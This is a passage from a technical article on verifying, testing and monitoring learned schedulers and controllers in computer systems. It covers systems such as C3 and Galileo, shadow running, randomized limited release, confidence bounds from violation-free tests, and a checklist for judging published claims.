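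The calculated range can be wider than the true one. If two neurons both copy x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but this method gives 0 ± 0.2. A safe controller can therefore fail the check, though passing it is still a proof. C3 includes the distance between the calculated range and the acceptable one in the reward, so the controller earns more reward as it gets closer to passing.

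C3 cut 95th-percentile queueing delay by up to 78% compared with Orca, while using about as much of the network's capacity. Yang and colleagues proved the property for large parts of the input space, but not all of it. The property covers only one decision at a time and requires no model of the network, so proving it doesn't show that a long series of acceptable decisions keeps delay low. The later version, *Canopy*, also grades how close a controller is to satisfying a property. The LDOS team's article for SIGOPS lists it as a EuroSys 2026 paper.

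Galileo, the system that Saxena, Vipat and colleagues presented at NSDI 2026, checks the outcome that users care about. Its property is that a chosen latency percentile stays below a limit, even if every service's arrival rate rises and its processing rate falls by up to a fraction δ. To calculate this, it models each service as a queue with random arrivals whose waiting requests share the processor equally. For a request that needs only one service, the model gives

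99th-percentile latency = ln(100) / (μ − λ),

where μ is the processing rate and λ is the arrival rate. The server from the earlier examples, with 100 and 80 a second, gives these results:

| Change allowed for (δ) | Processing rate | Arrival rate | 99th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 230 ms |
| 5% | 95 | 84 | 419 ms |
| 10% | 90 | 88 | 2,303 ms |

The server appears to meet a limit of 300 milliseconds, but it fails if the check allows for even a 5% change. If a learned autoscaler proposed keeping capacity the same, a check allowing for a 10% change would reject that action and raise capacity to about 115 requests a second. Galileo replaces actions this way both in training and in use. For chains of services, it fits a curve to measured latencies and estimates how the curve would move, because measuring every service's rates would slow the application.

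Saxena and colleagues report up to 99.4% fewer missed latency targets, using up to 22% more processor capacity on average. Both figures are maximums, so a typical application might gain less. The extra capacity could also cancel much of the learned autoscaler's saving. If a controller that saved 26% then needed 22% more capacity, its saving would fall to about 10%.

Galileo's bounds are "provable" only within its model. On average, the fitted curve put 99th-percentile latency at 0.83 to 1.01 times the measured value, depending on the type of request. If the same error carried over to a bound of 100 milliseconds, the real latency could be 120 milliseconds. Galileo also takes about 210 seconds to update its estimate of how latency responds to changes and uses the old estimate in the meantime, so a sudden shift could be over before the update finishes.

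*Agar* (2026), which proposes a more data-driven method for microservices, argues more broadly that formal reasoning about performance needs detailed models of the algorithms and is therefore limited in scope. Galileo's approach would be hard to apply to a kernel scheduler, because tasks move between queues and compete for caches. C3's approach looks easier to adapt. It could check, for example, that a placement network never picks a core whose queue is 20 tasks longer than every other core's. This would rule out one kind of terrible decision, but it wouldn't show that the remaining decisions are good.

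### Shadow running and limited release

In shadow running, the learned controller receives live measurements and makes decisions, but the existing heuristic still controls the machine. The operator can measure how long predictions take under real load, how often inputs look unfamiliar, and how often the two policies disagree. Shadow running should also expose crashes and memory leaks, with little risk beyond the processor time the shadow copy uses.

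If the controller would have placed 2% of tasks differently from the heuristic, shadow running can't show which placements were better, because the log contains only the results of the heuristic's choices. The controller is also never tested on the queues that its own decisions would have produced. A policy that slowly overloads one core could look excellent in shadow, because the heuristic keeps the queues even.

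Factories provide some of the best examples of handing control to an automated scheduler gradually. According to Liu and colleagues, a learned scheduler at the chipmaker Micron first made shadow recommendations, and engineers decided each shift whether to follow them. Micron later reported letting it act on its own. At a Seagate factory, where a conventional optimizer makes the schedule, managers extended its control to more tools as operators confirmed its decisions. People can review a factory schedule before it is used, but a processor scheduler that places work every 20 milliseconds is too fast for that. It therefore has to go from shadow running to a limited release in which its decisions take effect without review.

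The operator should choose the machines for a limited release at random and compare them with similar machines that keep the heuristic. If engineers choose the least busy machines, the new controller will look better than it is. The release should include at least one daily peak, since a policy that wastes 4% of capacity may do no visible harm at night.

Even a randomized comparison can hide harm when servers running the new scheduler share traffic with servers running the old one. Suppose a load balancer sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. A server with a bad scheduler works more slowly, so it receives fewer requests, and its latency may look almost normal while the other servers do the extra work. The operator should therefore compare how many requests each server completed as well as how long they took.

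### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a controller makes 3,000 decisions in a limited release without once violating a safety rule. If each decision independently had probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n decisions would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a scheduler makes 3,000 decisions in a test without violating the rule, the upper limit on its violation rate is about 0.1%. At 50 decisions a second, that test takes only a minute, and the scheduler could still violate the rule once every 20 seconds on average. In general, a test of length t with no violations can't rule out an average of one every t/3. For example, a day without violations can't rule out one every eight hours, and ruling out more than one a year would take three years without a violation on one machine.

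Real decisions aren't independent, which weakens the result further. A long queue affects every placement until it clears. Suppose conditions stay much the same for ten seconds at a time, so that each block of 500 decisions amounts to one independent trial. The 3,000 decisions then provide six trials, and the upper limit becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.

More than a third of all ten-second periods could contain a violation. Testing on many machines at once helps less than it seems to if they all serve the same customers, because one burst can affect them all.

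The calculation also assumes that future conditions match those of the test. Suppose a controller never violates a rule under its usual workload but does so in 10% of its decisions under a new one. A test on the usual workload would find no violations, however long it ran, yet under the new workload the controller would violate the rule five times a second. If the controller keeps learning after the test, the result may not hold even under the same workload, because the operator tested an earlier policy.

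### Monitoring after full release

No test before release can cover every future workload, so monitoring has to continue for as long as the controller runs. Monitoring can detect slow drift, seasonal peaks and the effects of software updates. Wrong decisions are easy to miss because a badly placed task still runs, but later than it should.

Permanently keeping a small, randomly chosen group of machines on the heuristic can reveal such losses. If latency rises in both groups, the workload has probably become harder, but if it rises only under the learned controller, the policy is probably the cause. Old measurements are a poor substitute because workloads can change. On Puffer, picture quality under the simple rule differed between the earlier and later trials, and Alomar and colleagues concluded that the viewers and their networks had changed.

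Whenever the learned controller is better, the comparison group performs worse than it could. Detecting a slight loss in performance may take weeks with a small group, and a rare failure may never occur in it.

### What published studies report

Few published schedulers seem to have gone through the whole sequence, but nobody has a reliable percentage. Liu and colleagues classified 101 studies that apply learning to scheduling in factories, computing and other fields. They chose the studies to show a range of designs, and warn that their counts don't estimate how common any practice is.

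The review lists ten cases of schedulers working on real operations or equipment. Five were in routine use, all in factories or industrial plants, though in one the conventional optimizer stayed in charge. The other five were experiments: one ran a welding line for about 13 minutes and handled 23 requests, and four, including Decima, ran on computing clusters. The review found no account of routine use for any of the computing cases. It also found no documented independent check on Decima's schedule and no recovery procedure.

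Even the strongest industrial evidence covers few decisions by an operating system's standards. One learned scheduler ran for a year in a display-screen factory, and the published comparisons cover four months at about 480 decisions a day, or roughly 58,000 in total. A scheduler making 50 decisions a second would reach that total in under 20 minutes. The factory's system also produced a rule-based schedule each time and used a fixed formula to choose between it and the learned one. That safeguard is harder to provide when decisions are milliseconds apart.

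Liu and colleagues found more evidence across the studies of schedules that satisfied their constraints or performed well than of methods for detecting when a policy was operating outside its tested range. They also found little evidence of retesting after a change. Many systems had a fallback or a person who could intervene, but there was less evidence that these could produce an acceptable schedule in time.

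### A checklist for published claims

A reader can use these questions to judge a claim that a learned scheduler works well:

- *Baseline*: Did the researchers compare it with a tuned heuristic that had the same information and powers? Beating the Linux default may show only that the default was badly suited to the workload.
- *Tail*: Do the results include high percentiles and the longest wait, for background tasks as well as favoured ones? A 99.9th percentile calculated from 1,000 requests depends on just one or two of them.
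- *Seeds*: How many times did the researchers train the controller, and do they report every run? Five tests of one trained policy don't count as five training runs.
- *Type of shift*: Did the workload change suddenly, drift, return after an absence or include something new? Another day from the same set of records is usually a mild test.
- *Exploration cost*: Do the scores include the period when the controller was learning? A long grace period, like the one in the LCPO experiments, can leave out the worst delays.
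- *Overhead*: Do the results count the time and energy spent on collecting data, making predictions and retraining? If the controller needs cores of its own, the heuristic should have had the use of those cores in the comparison.
- *Fallback use*: How often did the fallback take over, and how did the system perform while it ran? If the fallback handled most of the difficult periods, the safety record belongs mainly to the heuristic.
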